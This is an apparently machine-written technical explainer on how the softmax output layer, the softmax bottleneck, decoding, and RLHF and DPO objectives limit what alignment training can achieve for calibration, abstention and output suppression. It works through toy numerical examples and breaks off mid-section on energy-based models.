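# How the output layer of language models limits what alignment training can achieve

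## How a language model turns scores into text, and how alignment training changes them

A large language model is a neural network that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A small program then picks one piece, appends it, and runs the network again. Developers train the model in two stages. Pretraining fits it to an enormous body of existing text. Post-training is all later training, and it turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses some requests and, ideally, answers "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Alignment training is the part of post-training meant to make the model behave as people want.

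Alignment training works imperfectly. Assistants still state wrong answers with confidence, answer questions that have no answer, and occasionally produce text that their developers tried to train away. The usual explanations are the data and the training objective, but another possible cause is the last stage of the network, which is nearly the same in every model. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) observes that designers keep changing the hidden layers while the output remains a single linear map followed by a function called softmax. That last stage, the list of text pieces, and the practice of producing them one at a time make up the model's output parameterization, the way its internal state becomes a probability distribution over text. It is simple enough to work through by hand.

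### One prediction from start to finish

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. One entry in the vocabulary marks the end of the text.

For each position the network computes a hidden state $h$, a vector of $d$ numbers from which it will predict the next token. The output layer, or unembedding matrix, has one row $w_i$ of $d$ numbers for each token. Multiplying a token's row by the hidden state gives that token's score, its logit:

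$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

In one of Godey and Artzi's experiments, the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens and the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the matrix has about 200 million entries. A toy model might have only four tokens ("Yes", "No", "Unsure" and the end marker) and a hidden state of two numbers. Suppose someone asks whether the museum is open today, and the network computes the hidden state $h = (2, 1)$. If the matrix row for "Yes" is $(1, 1)$, the logit for "Yes" is $1 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 1 = 3$.

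Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. Softmax makes probabilities of them by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Most definitions include a temperature $T$, a number that divides the logits first:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ the four exponentials in the toy model add up to 31.19, and "Yes" gets 20.09 / 31.19 = 0.644.

| Token | Row | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability, T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
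|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (1, 1) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 | 0.865 | 0.455 |
| No | (1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 | 0.117 | 0.276 |
| Unsure | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 | 0.016 | 0.167 |
| end marker | (−1, 2) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.102 |

Temperature changes how peaked the distribution is but not the order of the tokens. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, prove that as $T$ approaches zero, all the probability collects on the highest logit, and as $T$ grows without bound, every token approaches the same probability, here one quarter.

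The decoding program now has to pick. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it answers "Yes" every time. Full sampling draws from the whole distribution, and about one answer in eleven is "Unsure". Truncated sampling discards the improbable tokens, rescales the rest to add up to one, and then draws. The common versions differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. With $k = 2$ the toy model can only answer "Yes" (now 0.731) or "No" (0.269).
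- Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach $p$. With $p = 0.95$ it keeps three, because "Yes" and "No" together only reach 0.881.
- Min-p keeps every token with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. At 0.1 the bar is 0.064, and only the end marker falls below it.

Deployed systems mostly sample, at default temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, ran thirteen open-weight models on grade-school arithmetic and ten-option exam questions to see when truncation improves accuracy. Six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the exam questions as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, mostly because their text degenerated until it hit the length limit or never reached an answer. Truncation recovered most of that loss in the fragile models La Rosa tested it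 on. It gave no improvement at 0.7 or 1.0 on models that held their accuracy, though the data don't rule out a gain of up to 9 points. So for a robust model at ordinary settings, truncation seems to matter little for accuracy, but it does affect what the model can produce at all.

Suppose the draw gives "Yes". The program appends it, the network computes a new hidden state, say $(-1, 1)$, and the same four rows now give logits of 0, −1, 1 and 3. The end marker has probability 0.831. The probability of the complete text, "Yes" and then nothing, is the product 0.644 × 0.831 = 0.535. For a text $y$ of $n$ tokens in answer to a prompt $x$, the product rule reads

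$$p(y \mid x) = p(\text{end} \mid x, y)\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. This is the autoregressive factorization. Softmax normalizes each factor on its own, over the vocabulary, and nothing ever compares whole texts with one another. (Energy-based models do that instead, scoring each complete output once.) The end marker has a job in the formula too. Without a decent chance of stopping at each step, some of the probability would leak away to texts that never end. Cotterell and colleagues show that a bounded hidden state prevents the leak, since softmax then keeps the end marker's probability above some fixed floor.

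### Two properties of softmax

Adding 10 to all four logits in the table changes no probability, because every exponential grows by the same factor $e^{10}$, which cancels in the division. Softmax therefore depends only on differences between logits. The log of the ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their logits divided by the temperature, $\log(p_i/p_j) = (z_i - z_j)/T$. At $T = 1$, a token whose logit exceeds another's by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever their absolute values. The probabilities don't preserve the absolute level of the logits, which might have carried information such as "none of these fits".

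The probabilities also have to add up to one, so no token can gain without a loss elsewhere. Raise the logit of "Unsure" from 1 to 3 and its probability climbs from 0.087 to 0.414, while "Yes" drops to 0.414, "No" to 0.152 and the end marker to 0.021. Each of the three losers shrinks by the same factor, 0.642. For small changes at $T = 1$ the rule is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1 - p_i), \qquad \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = -p_i\,p_j \quad (i \neq j)$$

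Lowering one token's score redistributes the probability it loses among the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already have, so the most likely of them gains the most.

That calculation changed one logit and held the rest fixed, which a real network usually cannot do. The network computes all the logits from one shared hidden state, which has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. The resulting limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

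The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so softmax gives a token probability zero only if its logit is minus infinity, as Cotterell and colleagues note. A model's support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. Under full sampling, this is every text that the vocabulary can spell. Only truncation or an explicit ban on a token removes texts from this set.

### What alignment training does to the scores

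Post-training leaves this machinery in place and changes the numbers that flow through it. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses and the model learns to predict them. The loss is the one from pretraining, cross-entropy, summed over the tokens of the demonstration:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Minimizing this loss makes each token of the demonstration more probable. If the right answer in the toy model was "No", the loss is −log 0.237 = 1.44. A training step then raises the logit of "No" in proportion to 1 − 0.237 and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's probability.

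Demonstrations are expensive, and people find it easier to compare two responses than to write one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its authors used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, then had people rank several responses to each of 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a language model with the unembedding matrix taken off and a single number $r(x, y)$ in its place. With $y_w$ for the response that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost, its loss is

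$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. In words: score the winner above the loser. This is softmax over two items, so again only differences count, and the InstructGPT authors had to fix the zero point by hand. The reward model itself, though, has no vocabulary to spread probability over. It can score any response as high or low as it likes. The constraints return when the language model has to act on those scores.

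That happens in the reinforcement learning step. The model, which people now call the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

(the loss is the same expression with its sign reversed). Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. The KL term averages $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The objective favors high reward but penalizes departures from the reference, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Developers do not need a reward model for tasks where a program can check the answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a run, in which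 every training prompt came with an automatic correctness check.

This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

It is a softmax again, this time over whole responses, with $\beta$ where the temperature was. Treat the four tokens of the toy model as four complete responses, and give "Unsure" a reward of 1 and everything else 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum raises the log-probability of "Unsure" by 2 relative to the others, which lands on exactly the distribution worked out above: 0.414 for "Unsure" and 0.414 for "Yes". Going all the way to "Unsure" would earn the full reward of 1 but cost 1.22 in penalty. The compromise scores 0.22 after the penalty, and staying put scores 0.09. So about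 59% of the toy model's answers still earn nothing after *perfect* training, and softmax is not to blame. The objective asked for that result. (At $\beta = 0.1$ the probability of "Unsure" would be 0.9995.)

$Z(x)$ is the partition function, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. With four responses it is trivial. With all possible texts it is hopeless, and Rafailov and colleagues found a way around it. Solve the equation above for the reward and you get $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt; in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, that term cancels. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) substitutes the result into the reward model's loss and trains the policy straight from the comparisons:

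$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

where $\Delta_w$ is the value of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the winning response and $\Delta_l$ its value for the losing one. In words: relative to the reference, widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. The quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the implicit reward. For a policy at the toy optimum it is 0.78 for "Unsure" and −0.22 for "Yes", a difference of 1, just as the true rewards differ by 1. The loss for that pair has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31.

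But the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. A different policy could give "Unsure" 0.05, "Yes" 0.05, "No" 0.87 and the end marker 0.03. The DPO loss on this pair would still be 0.31, even though the preferred answer has fallen from 0.087 to 0.05 and most of the probability has gone to "No", which no one compared with anything. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this outcome likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Comparisons covering all four answers would have ruled out the bad policy in the toy model, but real text has too many possible answers to compare them all.

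The exact solution also assumes that the policy can represent any probability distribution over responses. A real network may not be able to, because of its shared hidden state and output layer.

### Calibration and abstention

Two of the behaviours that alignment training aims at concern uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should turn out correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the $n$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin:

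$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Suppose a model answers 60 questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 0.75. It then answers 40 questions with confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right, an accuracy of 0.60. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group's gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the 100 questions, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

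A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad ones. The model in this example got 69 of 100 questions right, so if it had reported a confidence of 0.69 every time, its ECE would be zero. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that a constant predictor can be perfectly calibrated. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, according to *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026).

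Confidence can mean several things for a language model. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, distinguish next-token calibration, which concerns the softmax probabilities, from semantic calibration, which concerns whether an answer to a question is right. A model can also state its confidence in words ("I'm about 80% sure"), which it generates as tokens like any other text. The standard way to correct the probabilities is to fit a single temperature on held-out questions with known answers. Mattei and Loureiro prove that this is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the top answer. A fitted temperature can therefore correct a model's general overconfidence without fixing its wrong top answers.

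Abstention means declining to answer. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) uses the term for a range of behaviour, from a plain "I don't know" to a refusal on grounds of harm, including partial cases in which the model declines but then guesses. The test suite *AbstentionBench* (2025) also accepts as abstention a response that points out what is wrong with the question.

Softmax has no output for "no answer". The token probabilities always add up to one, and sampling from even a flat distribution yields a token, so a maximally uncertain model still outputs a guess. To abstain, the model has to give high probability to a specific text that expresses ignorance, and that text competes with the answers for probability, just as "Unsure" competes with "Yes".

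### Four causes of a failure

When a post-trained model is overconfident, fails to abstain, or keeps producing output it should not, the cause could lie in any of four different places.

One kind of failure is a representation failure, in which no setting of the network's weights gives the distribution that people want. The softmax bottleneck is the usual suspected cause, and if it is the cause, more training cannot help.

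In a learning failure, suitable weights exist but training does not find them. Godey and Artzi give an example using an artificial language in which each text is one symbol repeated. They prove that a Transformer, the usual kind of language model, can in principle reproduce this language almost perfectly for any vocabulary size. But when they trained a model with a hidden state of 576 numbers on the largest vocabularies they tried, it did not learn the language properly at any learning rate they tested.

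An expression failure is another kind of failure, in which the model has information that its output does not show. Greedy decoding causes this in the toy model, where a reader sees the same "Yes" whether its probability was 0.644 or 0.999. It would be more worrying if a network's hidden state differed reliably between questions it can answer and those it cannot, but its text sounded equally confident on both.

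Finally, the objective or the data may favor the wrong outputs. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that predicted human text perfectly would assert it about half the time, and no change to the output layer would prevent that. The toy policy that still outputs "Yes" too often at $\beta = 0.5$ has the same kind of problem. The labels also contain some noise, since the people who ranked responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

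Only failures of representation, learning or expression can be evidence of a problem with the output parameterization, and even these can have other causes. A poor optimizer can cause a learning failure, and a model's text may omit its uncertainty because raters preferred confident answers, in which case the objective is the cause. One symptom can also have several causes at once.

Different kinds of evidence separate these causes to different degrees. A proof can show that a distribution is possible or impossible for every model that meets its assumptions, but not whether the case arises in practice. Controlled training experiments vary one thing and hold the rest fixed, so they are the best evidence about learning failures, but the models in them tend to be small. Measurements of finished models show that a failure occurs at a realistic scale and how large it is. They are much weaker evidence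 of its cause, because two released models differ in dozens of ways. Researchers can also replace the suspect part and see whether the failure goes away. If it persists, that part was probably not the main cause. If it disappears, that is fairly strong evidence that the part was responsible, although a new output layer usually also changes the training dynamics and the number of parameters, and either change could have removed the failure.

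## What proofs say about a single next-token choice

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved that the softmax bottleneck prevents a language model from producing some sets of next-token distributions. Their proof uses matrix rank. Every row of a rank-$r$ matrix is a weighted sum of the same $r$ rows, however many rows the matrix has.

### The rank bound

Take $N$ contexts (texts so far) and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Stack the hidden states of all the contexts into a matrix $H$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. The output layer $W$ has $V$ rows and $d$ columns, and their product contains every logit, with one row per context and one column per token:

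$$L = H W^\top$$

Each row of $L$ is a weighted sum of the $d$ rows of $W^\top$, and the weights are the $d$ numbers in that context's hidden state. So $L$ has rank at most $d$, however good the hidden layers are.

Softmax then subtracts one number from each row of logits to get log-probabilities:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$$

Subtracting the same number from every entry of a row is the same as subtracting a multiple of the row $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. Doing this to every row raises the matrix's rank by at most one, so the matrix of log-probabilities has rank at most $d + 1$. If the true log-probabilities have a higher rank, no setting of the weights gets every context right. Yang and colleagues also prove that a large enough $d$ removes the problem if the hidden layers can produce any hidden state for any context.

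Even simple data can exceed the bound. Suppose each token has one context in which it should have probability 0.8 and the other tokens should share the remaining 0.2 equally. The log-probability matrix then has full rank $V$, so an exact fit needs $d \geq V - 1$. Three tokens would need at least two dimensions, and the last section's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens would need at least 49,151, about twelve times the 4,096 that the model had.

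Yang and colleagues only hypothesize that natural language's log-probability matrix has a high rank. They say that a rigorous proof is difficult because no one has access to the true distribution. They argue intuitively that a small change in context can greatly change which words are likely to come next. For example, "North" is often followed by "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They also doubt that a few hundred basic meanings could generate all the others, as a low rank would imply. Their hypothesis seems plausible, but even if it is true, the theorem guarantees only an error in at least one context and doesn't give its size. An error of one part in a million in the probability of a rare word would satisfy it. To judge whether the bottleneck matters for alignment, one needs to know which distributions the output layer cannot represent.

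### Tokens that can never win

The smallest interesting case has three tokens and a hidden state of one number, $h$. Let the output rows be 1, 0 and −1, so that the logits are $h$, 0 and $-h$. The middle token has probability

$$p_{\text{middle}} = \frac{1}{e^{h} + 1 + e^{-h}}$$

The sum $e^h + e^{-h}$ is smallest at $h = 0$, where it equals 2, so the middle token's probability never exceeds one third. At $h = 1$ the three probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and at $h = -1$ the outer two swap. If the outer tokens meant "Yes" and "No" and the middle one meant "I don't know", greedy decoding would never output "I don't know", whatever the hidden layers computed. Sampling would still produce it up to a third of the time.

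The four-token model of the last section has the same defect, even though its hidden state has two numbers. Its row for "Unsure", $(0, 1)$, lies exactly halfway between the rows for "No", $(1, 0)$, and the end marker, $(-1, 2)$. The logit of "Unsure" is therefore always the average of the other two logits, which gives

$$p(\text{Unsure})^2 = p(\text{No}) \cdot p(\text{end})$$

in every context. An average cannot exceed both of the numbers it averages, so "Unsure" never wins outright, and its probability stays below one third. The ideal result of reinforcement learning in that section gave it 0.414. No hidden state can produce that distribution while the rows stay as they are. Training would have to move the rows too, and every other context depends on the same rows.

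Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, prove the general version. Picture each token's row as a point in $d$-dimensional space, and stretch a skin tightly around all the points. This skin is the boundary of their convex hull. A point inside the hull is a weighted average of other points, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, and for every hidden state at least one token on the hull scores higher. (A word-specific bias added to the logits can shift the bound, but Demeter and colleagues found the biases in their models to be small.)

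They then trained small recurrent language models on Wikipedia text and looked for such words in them. For each word they recorded the highest probability it reached anywhere in the training text, then averaged this figure separately for the top 500 words inside the hull and the top 500 others.

| Hidden dimension | Words classed as inside the hull | Average highest probability, inside | Average highest probability, others |
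|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% |
| 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% |
| 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% |

Rare words might get low probabilities for other reasons, so the researchers compared these models with one that counts three-word sequences and has no output matrix. At 200 dimensions, the counting model's comparison figure was 12.5%, about a hundred times the neural model's figure for interior words. This suggests that the geometry contributed to the interior words' low probabilities. The counts of interior words are less reliable, because an exact test was too slow and the researchers tuned the approximate test's threshold to flag at least 1,000 words per model.

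Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, built an exact test. They call a token unargmaxable if no hidden state gives it the highest logit. A token $t$ can win if some $h$ satisfies

$$(w_t - w_i) \cdot h > 0 \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

A token can be the top choice only if some hidden state gives it a higher score than every other token, where a token's score is the dot product of the hidden state and the token's row in the output matrix (plus a bias term, where the model has one). These conditions are linear inequalities, so linear programming can decide whether they have a solution. Doing this for a whole vocabulary is slow, so Grivas and colleagues first try a faster search. They start with the token's own row as the hidden state. If another token wins, they reflect the hidden state across the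 plane where the two tokens tie and try again, up to 2,500 times. They run the linear program only on tokens that never win in this search.

"Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice" tested 150 public models for unargmaxable tokens, which can never be a model's top choice, whatever the input. None of the seven language models, including GPT-2, had any, and a quick search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average to show this. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had such tokens, all from one family of 32 models with 512 dimensions. The tokens were mostly single characters and garbled strings. Only two were word stems, including "erecti", which appeared mainly in misspellings and rare clinical terms that the model can spell with other tokens.

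This is unsurprising in high dimensions. Grivas and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 rows are random, none should be unargmaxable once $d$ passes about 30. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every point lies farther out than all the others in some direction. So it is very unlikely that a mainstream model fails to say "I don't know" because those words can never score highest. However, the tokens at risk are the infrequent ones, and a special abstention token that developers add after pretraining starts out infrequent, so it would be worth running the test on that token.

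### Two dimensions are enough for the top choice

On a line, only the two end points can win. On a circle, every point is on the hull. Give the three tokens rows of length one at angles of 120 degrees: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. To make a token win, point the hidden state along its row, with length $\alpha$. That token's logit is $\alpha$, the other two logits are $-\alpha/2$, and its probability is

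$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-1.5\alpha}}$$

This probability is one third at $\alpha = 0$, 0.8 at $\alpha = 1.39$ and 0.99 at $\alpha = 3.53$. Any of the three tokens, including "I don't know", can be the most likely by any margin.

Godey and Artzi prove that the same construction works for any vocabulary. All $V$ rows lie at different points of the unit circle, and the hidden state points towards the row of the token that should rank first. As the hidden state's length grows from zero, that token's probability rises continuously from $1/V$ towards one, passing through every value in between. So for any $d \ge 2$, there are weights that put the right token first in every context and give it the right probability to any precision, since any extra dimensions can stay at zero. In principle, the bottleneck therefore never prevents greedy decoding from choosing the right token.

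The proof allows hidden states of any length, but when the rows are crowded onto a circle, the required length can be impractical. With 49,152 evenly spaced rows of length one, giving one token a probability of 0.8 requires a hidden state about 250 million long. Numbers of that size are 16 apart in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer could not represent the gap of about 2 between that token's logit and its neighbors'. In a more realistic 4,096 dimensions, 49,152 random directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, and a hidden state about 12 long is enough.

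The circle also shows that the theorem doesn't control how the other tokens share the remaining probability. Nearly all of the remaining 0.2 goes to the winner's two neighbors, about 0.1 each. In the earlier example, the other tokens were supposed to share it equally, which requires 49,151 dimensions according to the rank bound. The two results don't conflict, because the theorem fixes only one probability per context, while the rank bound applies when all the probabilities are fixed.

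Between these extremes are contexts in which several tokens should be likely at once. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives an example that goes back to work by Chang and McCallum. Training tends to give similar words similar rows, and the rows for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" can form a parallelogram, with the step from "man" to "king" equal to the step from "woman" to "queen". In that case

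$$p(\text{king}) \cdot p(\text{woman}) = p(\text{queen}) \cdot p(\text{man})$$

in every context. Suppose a sentence should continue with either "king" or "woman", at equal odds. If both have probability $q$, then "queen" and "man" together have at least $2q$, and $q$ cannot exceed one quarter. At least half of the probability goes to words that do not fit, or to one that does not fit at all. Each of the four words could still win on its own.

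"King" and "woman" are opposite corners of the parallelogram, and the segment between them passes through its interior. To let any two tokens share the top place, the rows must form a shape in which an edge of the hull joins every pair of points. With many tokens, that takes four dimensions. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, generalize this. They prove that suitable rows exist for every uniform distribution over $k$ tokens once

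$$d \geq 2k$$

The mathematics comes from the study of polytopes, which generalize polygons to higher dimensions. When $d \geq 2k$, the rows can be arranged so that any $k$ of them form a face of their convex hull. A hidden state perpendicular to that face, pointing outward, gives the $k$ tokens equal logits, higher than all the others, and lengthening the hidden state drives the other tokens' probabilities towards zero. For $k = 1$ the condition is $d \geq 2$, and the shape is the polygon on the circle. For $d = 4{,}096$ it allows any 2,048 tokens to be equally likely.

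Their condition assumes ideal rows and ideal hidden states. If the hidden states are slightly off, random rows still give a good approximation, but the required dimension grows by a further factor proportional to $\log(V/k)$. Even with this larger requirement, the result probably covers most contexts. Godey and Artzi measured how spread out an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's predictions are on web text and reported that a non-negligible share had an entropy above 5, which in natural-log units corresponds to about 150 equally likely tokens.

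In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) ask when a model can give accurate probabilities, equal or not, to the $m$ most likely tokens. They prove that even a random output matrix can do this for "rather large" values of $m$, provided the probabilities of all other tokens are allowed to be wrong, and they support the bounds with tests on random and trained matrices. They also derive an upper limit on $m$ for any trained matrix. One such limit follows from counting. The ratios among $m$ probabilities amount to $m - 1$ independent numbers, and the hidden state supplies only $d$, so $m$ can be at most $d + 1$ if the ratios are to be arbitrary.

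This is mostly good news for calibration and abstention, because an answer competes with only a handful of alternatives and perhaps a few ways to begin a refusal, far fewer than 2,048. A representation failure at this step would require an unlucky arrangement of particular rows, like the parallelogram, and the size of the hidden state alone doesn't produce such an arrangement.

### Softmax never gives exactly zero

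Suppressing an output raises a different problem, because every token with a finite logit keeps some probability. At a temperature of one, a token's probability relative to the top token's falls tenfold for every 2.3 points between their logits. A gap of 27.6 reduces it to about one trillionth. If the rows of the output matrix are perpendicular and of length one, a hidden state of length 27.6 along the top token's row produces this gap.

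However, the many other tokens add up. If all 49,151 of them have logits 27.6 below the top one, their combined probability is about one in 20 million. Pushing that below one in a trillion takes a gap of 38.4, which is larger by $\log 49{,}151 \approx 10.8$ but still modest. The lack of an exact zero is therefore a weak limit on a single choice of token. It matters to someone who wants a guarantee that a token will never be chosen, which requires banning the token, truncating sampling, or replacing softmax with a mapping that can output exact zeros.

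Shared rows can limit suppression more than positivity does. In the parallelogram, the model can make "king" arbitrarily unlikely, but only by making "queen" or "man" unlikely too. Suppose training has to bring "king" down to one in a trillion in some context. The product of the probabilities of "queen" and "man" must then be at most one in a trillion, so at least one of these harmless words falls to one in a million or lower.

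### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All the positive results above show that suitable rows and hidden states exist. They assume that the hidden layers produce the ideal vector for each context. Zucchet and colleagues also analyze the opposite case, in which each context comes with a random hidden state and only the output matrix can be adjusted. The number of contexts for which the matrix can rank the right $k$ tokens on top is then proportional to $Vd/k$, up to logarithmic factors. A context with ten plausible continuations therefore uses about ten times as much of the matrix's capacity as a context with one.

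Even where the right weights exist, gradient descent can take very long to approach them. Zucchet and colleagues solve the simplest case exactly: one context, $k$ equally likely correct tokens, and training by small gradient steps on the cross-entropy loss. All logits start equal. The gap $g$ between correct and incorrect tokens then grows with training time $t$ (the number of steps times the learning rate) according to

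$$\frac{k^2}{V}\left(e^{g} - 1\right) + \frac{k(V - k)}{V}\,g = t$$

With one correct token and $V = 49{,}152$, a gap of 10 takes about 10 units of time, a gap of 20 about 9,900, and a gap of 27.6 about 20 million. The push on a wrong token is proportional to its probability, so it fades as the token becomes rare. One in a trillion is easy to represent, and by this route it is very slow to reach. (Real training uses other optimizers and many contexts that share weights, so the figures show only the shape of the curve.)

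The same researchers trained a small Transformer on artificial text with known next-word probabilities. Among contexts that appeared equally often, its predictions were worse when more next words were plausible, and it consistently gave some probability to words that should have had none. A larger hidden dimension helped in the ambiguous contexts and made almost no difference where only one word could follow. This fits the proofs well, but a larger dimension also changes training, for instance because less gradient information is lost in the output layer.

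The repeated-symbol language from the last section is the clearest case in which a solution exists but training fails to find it. Two dimensions are enough in theory, yet Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, again report that ordinary Transformers fail a trivial copying task when the vocabulary is large. Training does sometimes succeed. The LessWrong post *neural networks learn bloom filters* describes a small network that learned to spread probability over a few given tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width, apparently using a discrete scheme unlike the standard construction. Grivas and colleagues suspect that the difficulty varies from token to token. In some translation models, their search needed thousands of steps to find a hidden state that made a given token the most probable, and they conjecture that a network trained by gradient descent would struggle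 to reach that state.

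## What proofs say about whole responses: temperature, banned strings and rare outputs

Preference learning uses judgments of complete responses, but the output layer scores only the next token. Changing a token's probability therefore affects every response that begins with that token. The proofs in this section concern the distribution over whole responses that training aims for, and whether token-by-token generation can produce it.

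### What KL-penalized training asks for

The first section gave the exact solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty: the reference model's probability for each response, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. The derivation is short, and Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, include a version of it. Call the proposed solution $\pi^*$ and, as in DPO, solve its formula for the reward:

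$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Put this into the training objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$, and the reference model cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the objective is highest only at $\pi = \pi^*$.

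The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is positive for every finite reward, so the optimum has the same support as the reference model, and every response that the reference model can produce remains possible. Suppose that bad responses have a total probability of 1% under the reference model and that their reward is 5 lower than that of all other responses. At $\beta = 1$, their odds shrink by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, which reduces their total probability to about 7 in 100,000. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is $e^{10}$ and the probability is about 5 in 10 million. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability is about 2 in $10^{24}$, which is zero in practice.

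As in the first section's toy model, this remainder comes from the objective. But at $\beta = 1$, a policy that never gave a bad response would score only 0.00007 below the optimum.

The same arithmetic limits how much reinforcement learning can increase good behavior that starts out rare. If the reference model outputs "I don't know" once in a million responses to some question, and the reward for that response is 5 higher than for the others, the optimum raises its probability to 0.015% at $\beta = 1$ and to 2.2% at $\beta = 0.5$. A model that almost never abstains before reinforcement learning may therefore rarely abstain after it, even if the reward clearly favors abstention and optimization is perfect. Training on supervised examples of abstention beforehand would raise the starting probability.

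### A next-token model can match any scoring of whole responses

The optimum above is an energy-based model, with $r/\beta + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the score of each complete response. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that every energy-based model over responses of bounded length equals exactly one autoregressive model, and vice versa.

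Suppose someone asks who wrote an obscure poem, and an energy-based model can give only four responses: "By Adams", "By Brown", "By Clark" and "Unknown". The model gives each name a score of 0 and "Unknown" a score of 0.69. The exponentials of these scores are 1, 1, 1 and 2. Dividing each by their sum, 5, gives each name a probability of 0.2 and "Unknown" a probability of 0.4.

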